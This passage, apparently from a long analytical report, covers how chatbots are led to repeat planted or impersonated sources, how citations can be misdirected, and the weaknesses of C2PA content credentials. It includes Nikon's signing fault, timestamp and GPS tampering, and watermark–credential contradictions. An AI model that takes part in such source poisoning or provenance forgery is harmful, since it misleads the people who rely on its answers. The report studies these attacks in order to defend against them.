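That contest never took place, so nobody else had written about it and the chatbots had no other source to compare with his page. A false claim about a well-covered subject should be harder to plant, but Germain's report also described commercial cases in more crowded fields, including hair transplant clinics, cannabis gummies and firms selling gold investments for retirement. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports that companies increasingly pay consultants to get them into chatbots' recommendations.

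### How a reader could recognise a planted source

Readers can spot some planted sources by checking them. Anyone who opened Germain's page could see that the champion owned the website. A search for the Foundation to Battle Injustice would reveal the sanctions. The clearest warning was in two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about bixonimania, an invented eye condition. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström created them to test whether chatbots would treat the condition as real. Mind Matters reports that the papers thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" and included the statement "this entire paper is made up".

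By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* (Walker, 2026) reports that three researchers in India also treated it as real, citing the preprints in a paper for the medical journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Reading the preprints would have exposed the hoax, and the researchers had more reason to read them than most chatbot users would, because they were writing a scientific paper.

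Germain and Osmanovic Thunström both intended to reveal what they had done. Someone selling a supplement would not admit the deception in the text, so these cases probably make planted sources look easier to recognise than they usually are.

A reader who finds nothing wrong with the text can still check who published it, but this works less well when the visible publisher is not the real one. ISD found ChatGPT citing verified news media alongside an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that a later NewsGuard audit found models sometimes confused established publications with Russian imitations of them. A reader who glances at a familiar name may make the same mistake.

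Comparing several sources is a sound check only if the sources are independent. If two unconnected websites would each repeat a false story one time in five, both would repeat it only one time in 25, so their agreement is good evidence. If one organisation runs both sites, the second adds no further evidence. Miller reports that the models in the Demos study cited the foundation's material through 437 different links across a group of connected sites. A reader who opened five of those links might think that five publishers had confirmed the story.

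A chatbot can help by identifying the interested party behind a claim. When NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. This was more informative than a link, but it depended on the model recognising the source.

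Without such a warning, a reader who clicks a citation may land on a propaganda site. According to the Ukrainian outlet Espreso, an investigation by Insight News Media found that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites in the last quarter of 2025. This was a small part of the larger sites' traffic, and nobody knows how many of the visitors were checking an answer. Visitors who were checking would have found the claim confirmed alongside more propaganda.

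### Sources that an answer leaves out

An outsider can't drop a source as the operator of an AI system can, but may be able to crowd it out, because only a few documents reach the model. A network that publishes millions of articles has many chances to be among them. None of these investigations measured how often a planted page displaced a better one, so this risk is plausible but undocumented.

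An omission is hard to notice even for a reader who opens every link, because the remaining citations may all be correct and the reader has no list of what the retriever found or rejected. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories whose only existing rebuttal was in Turkish. The chatbot found and summarised it for him. If it hadn't, an English-speaking reader would probably have concluded that nobody had rebutted the theories.

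A reader who searches independently may find the missing page if it ranks well elsewhere and is in a language they know. If the search fails, they can't tell whether the answer left out a rebuttal or nobody ever wrote one.

### Whether the mismatch is visible enough

Defenders of citations can reply that tampering leaves visible evidence, because an attacker who misdirects a citation cannot change the document it leads to. In *CiteShade*, the wrongly cited document always supported the correct answer. A careful reader might therefore notice that the document lacked the false claim and also find the correct answer there.

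The reply is right about invented and misdirected citations if someone reads the source, but Pew's browsing records suggest that very few people do. Even those who read it may not be able to tell whether the citation is right, because the questions in *CiteShade* required information from more than one document. The cited document could be relevant and accurate without stating the whole answer, and a reader might assume the rest came from another source.

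Mismatches between an AI answer and its cited sources also occur without tampering. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. A small share of these claims were fabrications, and the others lacked citations. Google responded that an overview sometimes draws on several pages. A reader who often sees such harmless mismatches will probably mistake a malicious one for careless citing.

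Proving that a publication never ran a story is harder still. When NPR and NewsGuard asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it. The claim came from a video impersonating *Le Point* that pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread. To check, a reader would have had to search the magazine's archive, probably in French, and trust that an empty result meant no such article existed. Meta AI did warn that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

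Checking an answer against its cited source does not expose a planted source, because the two agree. An attacker who expects readers to check therefore has a reason to plant a source instead of misdirecting a citation. However, a planted page usually carries an unfamiliar name, while a misdirected citation uses the name of a trusted source. Impersonation can reduce this drawback. The fake *Le Point* video made the false claim itself under the name of a magazine that many French readers know.

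## How signed content credentials work and where they have failed

The fake *Le Point* video used the magazine's name, which anyone can copy. Content credentials offer some protection against this because each one carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If *Le Point* signed its own videos, an impostor could still copy the logo but could not produce the magazine's signature.

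That protection depends on key holders signing only what they should and on validators rejecting a key once its owner has declared it unsafe. Both safeguards failed after Nikon added content credentials to a camera in August 2025. In April 2026, security researchers traced part of the failure to the C2PA standard itself.

### The life of a credential

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded high street with a camera that follows the C2PA standard. Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out how the camera builds a credential and how a validator checks it.

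The camera first writes statements, which C2PA calls assertions, about the picture. They might give the camera's model, include a small copy of the picture and record that the camera created the file. The camera makes some assertions itself and gathers others from elsewhere, and its signature covers both. A valid signature therefore doesn't mean that the camera observed everything it signed.

One assertion ties the record to the picture with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the bytes of a file. Changing a single byte produces a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to make a second picture with the same code. The fingerprints that Young and colleagues discuss match much less strictly.

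The hash may cover only part of the file. Some gap is unavoidable because the camera stores the credential, which contains the hash, inside the file, and a hash cannot cover itself. But a manufacturer can leave out other parts too.

The camera then computes a hash of every assertion, lists those hashes in a record called the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. Anyone who alters one layer runs into the next:

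| What someone changes | What the validator finds |
|---|---|
| The picture | Its hash differs from the one in the credential |
| The picture and the hash in the credential | The altered assertion differs from its hash in the claim |
| The picture, the hash and the claim | The signature no longer fits the claim |
| All of these, signed again with the forger's own key | The key does not belong to a trusted signer |
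| The scene in front of the camera | Nothing wrong |

A forger might also attach somebody else's credential to a picture. The credential's hash would not match the picture, and if the picture contains a watermark, a validator may be able to recover the original record, as Young and colleagues point out.

The fourth row of the table depends on certificates, which are documents in which a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a named holder. A second authority may vouch for the first, and so on, until the chain reaches an authority on the validator's trust list. C2PA points out that secure websites and signed PDF files use the same technology.

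C2PA's own trust list covers authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software, so the signer of the flood picture is the camera, not the photographer or the newspaper. Validators should also let users add other lists, and may let them keep a private "address book" of signers they choose to trust.

The camera can also obtain a timestamp. An independent time-stamping authority signs a statement that the camera's signature existed at a certain moment. This step is optional, but without a trusted timestamp the credential stops validating when the certificate expires, because the validator checks the certificate against today's date. If the file has a trusted timestamp, the validator checks whether the certificate was valid at that time instead.

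C2PA gives an example of a signed photograph whose credential "would remain valid indefinitely". Golaszewski and colleagues found that a signed image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

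Finally, the validator grades the credential as well-formed, valid or trusted, and each grade includes the requirements of the one before. It also returns more detailed success, failure and informational codes. A revoked certificate produces a failure code, but if the validator did not check for revocation, it returns only an informational code meaning "skipped". An app that reduces these results to a tick could easily fail to show that the check was skipped.

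A trusted result proves that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about this file, and that nobody has since altered the parts the signature protects. It does not prove that the statements are true. A picture would still pass if the camera's clock was wrong, or if the photographer had photographed a print of last year's flood in another town.

### The Nikon case

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that made the Z6III camera its first product to support its Authenticity Service, which attached content credentials to photographs. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust.

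Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a fault. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had shown that the camera would sign an image it had not taken. His first demonstration used a picture from a camera without a certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that in the following weeks he got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug piloting an airliner. The signed file contained an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

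Horshack obtained a genuine signature without breaking the camera's cryptography, as heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains. The camera lacked a working safeguard to stop it from signing anything except its own pictures.

Nikon suspended the service, and Nikon Rumors published the company's notice on 5 September in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). New users could no longer install certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's cloud service. Later that month, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. The credentials on those users' pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

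Honest customers therefore lost their credentials along with any forgers. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that revoking a key need not discredit every file signed earlier, since the key may have been compromised only later. That rule is sensible when a key is stolen on a known date, but the Nikon fault had existed since the launch, so a picture's age could not show that it was genuine. Nikon had good reason to withdraw all the credentials.

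Revoking the certificates did not stop validators from accepting the pictures because, PetaPixel reported, the available tools did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his images correctly failed validation. Nikon could not change that setting in other developers' software. Horshack asked the developers of one tool, c2patool, to make the check automatic, and said Nikon had done everything it could about the fault.

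The problem persisted months later. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, report that two validators gave conflicting results for an AI image that Horshack's camera had signed. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, although C2PA had certified both tools as conforming to its standard. Neither tool mentioned the revocation, so even a Verifieddit user would not have learned why the image failed.

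This oversight channel worked until its last step. Someone found the fault, published it, and persuaded a company with authority over the certificates to act, but a person checking the pug picture in Adobe's tool would still have seen a valid signature.

Nikon has been slow to repair its Authenticity Service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported on 25 August 2026 that the service was still disabled, almost a year after the launch.

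Other manufacturers have tried to tie the signature more closely to what the camera captured. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the pixel data at the sensor, then develops the picture on Apple's servers under an Apple signature. Signing that early should make it harder to insert a finished AI image. However, viewers must trust Apple instead of C2PA's certificates, and developers objected that someone could still photograph a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses that objection with a depth check, which Sony says can tell a real three-dimensional subject from a flat image. A staged scene with real people would presumably still pass as authentic in both systems.

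### What the 2026 security analysis tested

Horshack had exposed a fault in one camera and a weak default in several validators. Golaszewski and colleagues asked whether the standard itself was sound. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of C2PA's conformance programme, and published their analysis in April 2026, revising it in June. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, runs a photo forensics service and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021.

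Besides testing real files, the researchers carried out what they describe as the first formal analysis of C2PA's protocols. Formal analysis starts with a mathematical model of the signer, the validator and an attacker who can interfere with whatever passes between them. Software then searches for cases in which the signer and validator both follow the protocol but reach different conclusions. This method can find a weakness in a design even if it has not yet affected any product.

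C2PA makes two security claims. A validator should detect any tampering with the credential, and should detect changes to the protected parts of the file. Golaszewski and colleagues added three goals that they consider essential for any such system:

| Security goal | Promised by C2PA | Failure they found | Remedy they propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can alter the credential undetected | Yes | Validators may accept a revoked certificate | Require revocation checks, using methods that protect privacy |
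| Nobody can alter protected parts of the file undetected | Yes | The same | The same |
| Signer and validator agree on the time | No | Someone can replace the timestamp undetected | Bind the timestamp securely to the content |
| Conforming validators agree with one another | No | They sometimes contradict one another | Make consistent results compulsory |
| Nobody can alter any part of the file undetected | No | Someone can change the unprotected parts | Protect the whole file |

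The team conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five. However, in a February 2026 summary of the same research, Golaszewski and colleagues wrote that C2PA did make tampering with its assertions evident, and that in the team's formal models the signer and validator strongly agreed about those assertions.

The two results are consistent because they involve attackers with different access. An attacker without a trusted key still cannot change a credential's information about the camera, but one with a compromised key can sign anything. If the validator does not receive notice that the key was revoked, both of C2PA's promises fail. The weaknesses in timestamps and unprotected data give an attacker less power, but anyone who handles the file could exploit them without a key.

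The team call the underlying cryptography "battle tested" and blame the way the specification puts it together. C2PA allows certificates signed with established RSA and elliptic-curve methods. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so readers can't tell from the statement whether C2PA's signatures are affected.

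### Revocation and the privacy of viewers

C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect viewers' privacy. A validator usually learns a certificate's current status by querying the authority that issued it. If it does this whenever someone opens a picture, an observer may be able to tell what the person is looking at, which could be dangerous for someone in a police state who opens a photograph of a protest.

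Version 2.3 requires validators to try to find out whether a certificate has been revoked, but an online query depends on whether the validator "desires to verify" this, so a product that never sends such a query can still comply.

C2PA would prefer the camera to obtain a statement from the certificate authority, before signing, that its certificate is in good standing, and to attach that statement to the file. The viewer's software then does not need to contact anyone. C2PA presents this as a benefit of its use of trusted timestamps, which also allow a revocation to apply to only some of a key's signatures.

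This works well when the owner of a stolen key has already reported the theft, because neither the camera nor the thief could then obtain a fresh statement of good standing. It works badly when a camera's fault is discovered only after the camera has signed a fake, because the authority would have vouched for the camera in good faith that day. Under version 2.3, a validator that finds such a statement and a matching trusted timestamp may report that the certificate was not revoked, and an online check is optional.

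Golaszewski and colleagues suggest published revocation lists instead. A validator would download an authority's list of revoked certificates and search it privately, so the authority would not learn which certificate was being checked. C2PA forbids signing software to use these lists, stating that they take time to download and may be too large to attach to a file. These practical objections do not address the point that lists reveal less about viewers than individual queries do.

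NCC Group's *privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* describes a project that examined this security analysis alongside a paper on the surveillance risks that C2PA creates for journalists, activists and displaced people. It lists weak revocation among the security gaps that can affect privacy protections. Security and privacy need not always conflict, though. A social media platform could check each certificate on its own servers when somebody uploads a picture, and repeat the check daily, without revealing anything about the people who later view the picture.

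### Times, places and disagreements

The photograph of the flooded high street is useful as news only if the viewer knows when and where it was taken, but the time and place are among the less protected facts in a content credential.

The camera's signature protects the picture and is itself covered by a timestamp, but nothing in the signed data refers to that timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues changed an image's timestamp, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. The researchers also found that conforming validators may accept conflicting timestamps as valid.

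An honest time-stamping authority stamps only the current time, so replacing a picture's timestamp would normally make the picture look newer than it is. A genuine photograph of an old flood could appear to show a flood from this week. If the timestamp were removed from an authentic picture, the validator would check the certificate against today's date and reject the credential if the certificate had expired.

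C2PA lets a signer record its own "claimed time of signing" inside the protected data. A long gap between that time and the timestamp could alert an investigator. But validators don't have to check the claimed time, and those that do check only that it falls within the certificate's validity period and before the timestamp. A replacement timestamp that makes the file look newer would pass. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting evidence of the time into assertions that are themselves signed and timestamped, which they say would resist this manipulation.

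Location is also vulnerable on Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, which stores a picture's GPS coordinates in a part of the file that the hash leaves out. The researchers changed the coordinates of a signed photograph, and a conforming validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location without detecting the change. The phone had followed the C2PA standard, which protects only the parts of a file that the hash covers and allows exclusions so that people can remove sensitive details later.

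A photographer may need to delete the location of an interview to protect a source. The researchers would allow this by adding further signatures, so that the whole file stays protected and a viewer can tell an authorised deletion from tampering. Leaving the coordinates unsigned would also let the photographer hide them, but it would help attackers fake them. Showing a location next to a valid credential may lead viewers to assume that the signature covers it, so an interface could reduce the harm by marking unprotected details or leaving them out.

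In the researchers' tests, validators could also give opposite verdicts on files other than the Nikon image, including on whether AI had made them. The standard allows some disagreement, because a validator needs to support only one version, may ignore parts of a credential that it does not recognise, and can use additional trust lists. The researchers' goal therefore requires agreement only between validators that share a version and the same lists. They attribute the contradictions to missing version numbers, to rules that let validators overlook malformed data, and to certification that does not examine a product's code. These contradictions help forgers, who need only one widely used validator to accept a fake, and make it harder for honest publishers to get their work accepted by all of them.

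C2PA's conformance programme sets no security requirements for validators, so a validator can accept a revoked certificate and still conform. Golaszewski and colleagues report that certification relies largely on what companies say about their own products, and that nobody tests how a product functions. They want independent audits, which would be a useful check, but the auditors would need stricter rules to apply.

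### What C2PA has changed

Version 2.3, which C2PA dates to December 2025 and announced in February 2026, adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. The clearest example is that signing software can now declare which version of the specification it followed, so a validator no longer has to infer which rules apply, though the declaration is optional. The new version also lets software record which trust list it used to check the ingredients of an edited file, and clarifies how validators should handle responses about revocation.

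C2PA described the release as bringing "stronger security", with updates to how it validates data and detects tampering. But the main revocation problem remains, because online queries are still optional and revocation lists are still banned. The release also partly worsened the problem of unprotected data by extending exclusions to a hashing method that had not allowed them. The specification does provide an informational code for files with additional exclusions, which an app could use to warn viewers.

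Google also adopted some of the suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro. In February, the researchers had complained that the first Pixel 10 software left important metadata out of its signed claims, even though C2PA listed the phone at its highest assurance level.

C2PA published version 2.4 in April 2026, the same month the analysis appeared. Golaszewski and colleagues say the new version addresses none of their remaining concerns. C2PA's news page listed no reply to them as of 31 July 2026, when the coalition announced a new implementation guide.

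Validator makers can turn on revocation checks and tell users when a check did not run, without waiting for another version. That would have exposed the pug picture to anyone who opened it in Adobe's tool. Making timestamps tamper-evident and protecting the whole file would require changes to how cameras and editing programs sign, and pictures already signed would keep the old weaknesses.

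## Missing and conflicting credentials as viewers meet them

A validator can examine a credential only if it is still attached to the file. C2PA states that its design does not protect against someone removing a credential completely. Honest people also remove credentials, usually without knowing, when they take a screenshot or upload a picture to a site that discards them. Whether an attacker or an honest person removed the credential, the viewer sees a picture without one.

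### What a missing credential tells the viewer

How suspicious a missing credential should make someone depends on how many honest pictures have one. Suppose a second-hand site has 1,000 listings with pictures, and 100 of the pictures are deceptive, like the AI-generated sofa. Suppose also that no deceptive picture has a credential. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a picture without one is deceptive:

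P(deceptive | no credential) = P(no credential | deceptive) × P(deceptive) ÷ P(no credential)

The first term on the right is 1 and the second is 0.10. The third depends on the 900 honest pictures. These numbers are all invented:

| Honest pictures | Honest, no credential | Deceptive, no credential | Chance that a picture without a credential is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% have a credential | 855 | 100 | 100 ÷ 955 = 10.5% |
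| 95% have a credential | 45 | 100 | 100 ÷ 145 = 69% |
| 95% had one, but the site removed four in five | 729 | 100 | 100 ÷ 829 = 12% |

In the first row, the buyer has learned almost nothing, because one picture in ten was deceptive to begin with. In the second, the buyer has good reason to be suspicious, but would also suspect 45 honest sellers. The third row shows that putting credentials in nearly every camera achieves little if websites discard them.

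The current situation is much closer to the first row. Young and colleagues expect validators to find no usable provenance for most files until credentials become more common. For now, a missing credential leaves a picture's origin unresolved, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people will keep removing credentials unless viewers treat a missing one as suspicious, and that this suspicion makes sense only if honest media carry credentials too. Expecting honest media to carry them assumes a fairly centralised internet where the parties are not adversaries.

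The average share of genuine photographs that have credentials can also mislead a viewer. Even if it were 95% overall, it might be far lower for photographs from a war zone where people have old phones and intermittent internet access. The viewer should use the rate for that kind of photograph, but will rarely know it.

Viewers may take a missing AI label as a sign that a picture is real. That inference is reasonable only if platforms label most AI-generated pictures.

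### Which platforms keep and show credentials

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a content credential, and posted it on eight platforms with default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it did so in a description they had to click to see.

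Other tests used more files but measured whether platforms added an AI label, not whether they kept the credential. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that five platforms had labelled 169 of its 516 AI-generated posts. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved.

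Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran the most recent test on 21 September 2026 (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and also posted the eight videos on YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
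|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

Instagram went from worst to best between the two tests, but they used different tools and the second was small, so some of the change may not be real improvement. Labels can also be hard to find. In a larger collection of posts, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible, and the rest were in the post's description.

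Many of the failures had ordinary technical causes. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, used Indicator's March results to work out which signals each platform seemed to read. Google and OpenAI recorded that a picture was AI-generated in a C2PA credential, while Meta recorded it in unsigned metadata. Instagram seemed to read the unsigned metadata but not C2PA, and LinkedIn seemed to do the reverse. Pinterest read both but missed Google's images, because Google's credentials used a more complex form of C2PA than OpenAI's.

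Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals from the files, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached a record of its own AI label. A labelled video downloaded from one of the other platforms and posted elsewhere would usually carry no record of the label.

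All these tests used files that nobody had tried to disguise. To see what happens to posts that might do harm, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "war" and "flood" and examined 400 of the results by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated media that a viewer could take for real, and only 14 had a platform label. Deepfakes made up about 11% of the 400 posts and roughly 8% of the posts without a label, so a post without a label was only slightly less likely to be a deepfake than any post in the sample. The researchers counted only clear cases and may have missed the most convincing fakes.

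### Recovering a lost credential

A validator can find a stored copy of a lost credential by using an identifying number hidden in the picture as an imperceptible watermark. It then checks the picture against the hash in that copy.

After a platform compresses a picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the old record, even if the picture looks the same. The validator can still use the watermark to find that record, but the mismatch doesn't show whether someone compressed the picture or replaced a face.

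Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in 16 of those the original credential was still attached and matched the file. The other four reached high confidence because of the watermark, and all four required an exact copy of the signed picture. The combinations are not equally likely, so the counts are not success rates. But they suggest that a watermark will often recover a record that Young and colleagues would not show to the public.

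Watermark detection is probabilistic, so software sometimes misses a watermark or finds one that is not there. Skilled attackers can remove even the best current watermarks with little visible damage to the picture, and can forge a watermark if they learn how it works. Keeping the method secret makes forgery harder but prevents outsiders from checking pictures.

Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, studied whether one method could survive ordinary handling, resist forgery, and let anyone check a picture without secret information. Signed metadata resists forgery and anyone can check it, but it is easily lost. Watermarks survive ordinary handling but lack the other two properties.

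Fairoze and colleagues proved that a watermark with all three properties is possible in theory. Their design hides a signed summary of the picture's appearance in the picture. A validator checks the signature and compares the summary with the picture. But attackers can make current software produce matching summaries for different pictures. Public access has since improved a little, and Rijsbosch and colleagues could use free OpenAI and Google tools to look for those companies' marks. But users of these tools have to trust the company's answer, because they cannot run the detector themselves.

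A fingerprint is harder to strip because software computes it from the picture each time. It helps only if a company had already stored the original's fingerprint and a person reviews the possible matches. Young and colleagues note that keeping small copies of the originals for that review adds to the cost.

### When a credential and a watermark disagree

A watermark can also contradict a credential that is still attached. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, demonstrated this with 500 AI-generated images, each with a watermark identifying it as AI-generated and a valid credential that recorded only an edit by a person. The researchers did not need to break any cryptography, because C2PA does not require a signer to disclose that AI made a picture.

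The researchers then submitted one of the images to Content Credentials Verify, a public validator. The tool reported that the image was AI-generated when its credential disclosed the use of AI. When the same image carried the misleading credential, the tool described it as edited by a person and did not mention AI, because it does not read watermarks. It also warned that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, since the researchers had issued the certificate themselves. A certificate from a trusted authority would remove that warning.

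Nemecek and colleagues propose reading both signals and comparing them:

| | Watermark indicates AI | No watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid credential** | The two agree if the credential discloses AI, and conflict if it does not | The credential is the only evidence |
| **No valid credential** | AI probably made the picture, but its history is unknown | Nothing is known |

The comparison classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot. The strength of the watermark contributed a lot to this result. Software recovered at least 90% of the hidden data from every watermarked image, and the test required only 75%. Nobody had tried to remove the watermarks. If an attacker removed one, the image would move to the top right cell of the table, where nothing contradicts the false credential.

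A credential and a watermark can conflict without anyone having lied. A designer might touch up an AI-generated picture in a program that ignores watermarks, then export it with a credential that describes only the touch-up. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* sensibly treats a disagreement as a concrete reason to investigate. The comparison also treats AI origin as yes or no, so it has no good category for a genuine sports photograph in which AI altered one face in the crowd.

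The procedure Young and colleagues recommend could miss these conflicts. They advise a validator to check the credential first and skip the watermark if the credential is valid and matches the file. An image with a misleading credential from a trusted signer would therefore receive a high-confidence result. Young and colleagues use "high confidence" mainly to mean that nobody has changed the file or the credential since signing, but viewers may well take it to mean that the credential is true. Always reading the watermark would catch the conflict when the watermark survives, but it would require an extra check on every file.

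### Accurate results that mislead

Young and colleagues use the term "sociotechnical attacks" for deceptions that exploit how people understand provenance tools. Some of these attacks work even when the tool's result is correct. For example, an attacker who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can use AI to make a close copy of it. A detector correctly identifies the copy as AI-generated, and the attacker presents that result as evidence against the original. Showing only high-confidence results would not prevent this, because the result is correct. Young and colleagues think the only reliable protection is a digital signature on the original.

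Their proposal works better against a false date. An old photograph of a flood might contain an unsigned date, which anyone can edit. If a validator displays that date, someone could change it to pass off the flood as today's news. A validator that shows only signed information would leave the date out. A cruder deception is to paste a copy of the content credentials icon onto the picture. A viewer who has learned to look for the icon may then wrongly think that a validator has approved the picture.

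The recommendation to show fewer results can conflict with the aim of labelling more AI content. IPTC advises AI companies to record AI origin in both the credential and the unsigned metadata, so that more platforms will detect it. That would probably have prevented many of the missed labels in Indicator's audit. But anyone can edit unsigned metadata, so a platform that relies on it may label a genuine photograph as AI-generated. Young and colleagues say that if platforms show weaker signals at all, they should clearly distinguish them from strong ones.

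Viewers also have to learn a different display on each platform. In February 2026, the Microsoft team made an image with a content credential and posted it on several sites. LinkedIn displayed the credentials icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the person posting the image chose to disclose the use of AI, which someone trying to deceive viewers would not do.

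### How labels affect belief

User studies have found mixed effects when a label does appear. A review by Rijsbosch and colleagues cites several studies in which AI labels helped people recognise AI-generated content and counter misinformation. People generally valued the labels and wanted platforms to label all such content. Other studies found that people were confused about what the labels meant.

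The review also cites a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues and several publications from 2026 that question how well labels protect people. Together they raise three problems: labels do not cancel the harm of AI-generated content, they can make people doubt true claims that appear with AI-generated pictures, and they can make people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that has no label. One of the 2026 studies, by Clark and Lewandowsky, concerns deepfake videos that continue to influence people despite a warning.

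The effect on unlabelled content could easily outweigh the benefit. Platforms had labelled 14 of the 43 deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in searches on risky topics, leaving 29 unlabelled. Suppose that a label makes people 20 percentage points less likely to believe a deepfake. If people also became 10 points more likely to believe each unlabelled one, the loss would slightly exceed the gain:

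- Labelled deepfakes: 14 × 20 = 280
- Unlabelled deepfakes: 29 × 10 = 290

The 20 and 10 are invented, and the calculation assumes that equal numbers of people see each deepfake. It shows that partial labelling can do more harm than good even if every label works as intended. An attacker who can keep a label off a fake also gets the full benefit of the extra trust.

Labels may also discourage creators from disclosing AI use. Two studies in the review found that people can engage less with content labelled as AI-generated, so a creator who depends on views has a reason to leave the label off.

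These studies mostly concern labels that say AI made something, which are simpler than a credential with a signer and an editing history. Young and colleagues say research is still needed on how people respond to a mixture of media with and without credentials. It is therefore unclear whether most viewers would take a missing credential to mean "origin unknown", see it as a sign of fakery, or read nothing into it.

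### Legal duties to mark and show provenance

New laws should increase the amount of marked content. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output, and those who use it to make deepfakes must visibly disclose that they did. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

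The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which may cover many people who post deepfakes on social media. These two duties also do not require platforms to keep or display the marks. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues say that official guidance makes labelling a clear expectation, but the law does not directly require it.

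California's AI Transparency Act goes further. Young and colleagues give its main duties as they stood in early 2026:

| Start | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Offer users a visible mark, add a hidden one, and give the public a tool that detects the provider's content |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, keep it where technically feasible, show users what it reveals about origin, and let them inspect it |
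| January 2027 | Sites that host generative AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Offer users the option of attaching provenance data |

The platform duty addresses the stripping that The Washington Post found. The law asks for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, but Young and colleagues say current technology cannot deliver them. They are also concerned that the law could lead platforms to display altered, unsigned metadata, because some widely adopted standards do not require a signature.

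Early compliance was poor. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 AI providers that they believed were large enough for the California law to cover. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detection tool. Among those that did, only one tool correctly identified all the test images from its own company's AI.

Even with full compliance, some content would be unmarked. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no disclosure. Genuine photographs will also lack credentials for years, because California's requirement for camera makers covers only devices produced from 2028 for sale in the state, and owners can leave the feature off.

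## Whether software and auditors can do the checking instead

Few readers open citations, and opening one does not expose a planted source. Software could check every answer, and auditors could examine records that readers never see. What an automated check catches depends on the question it answers:

| Check | Question | Misdirected citation | Planted source | Omitted source |
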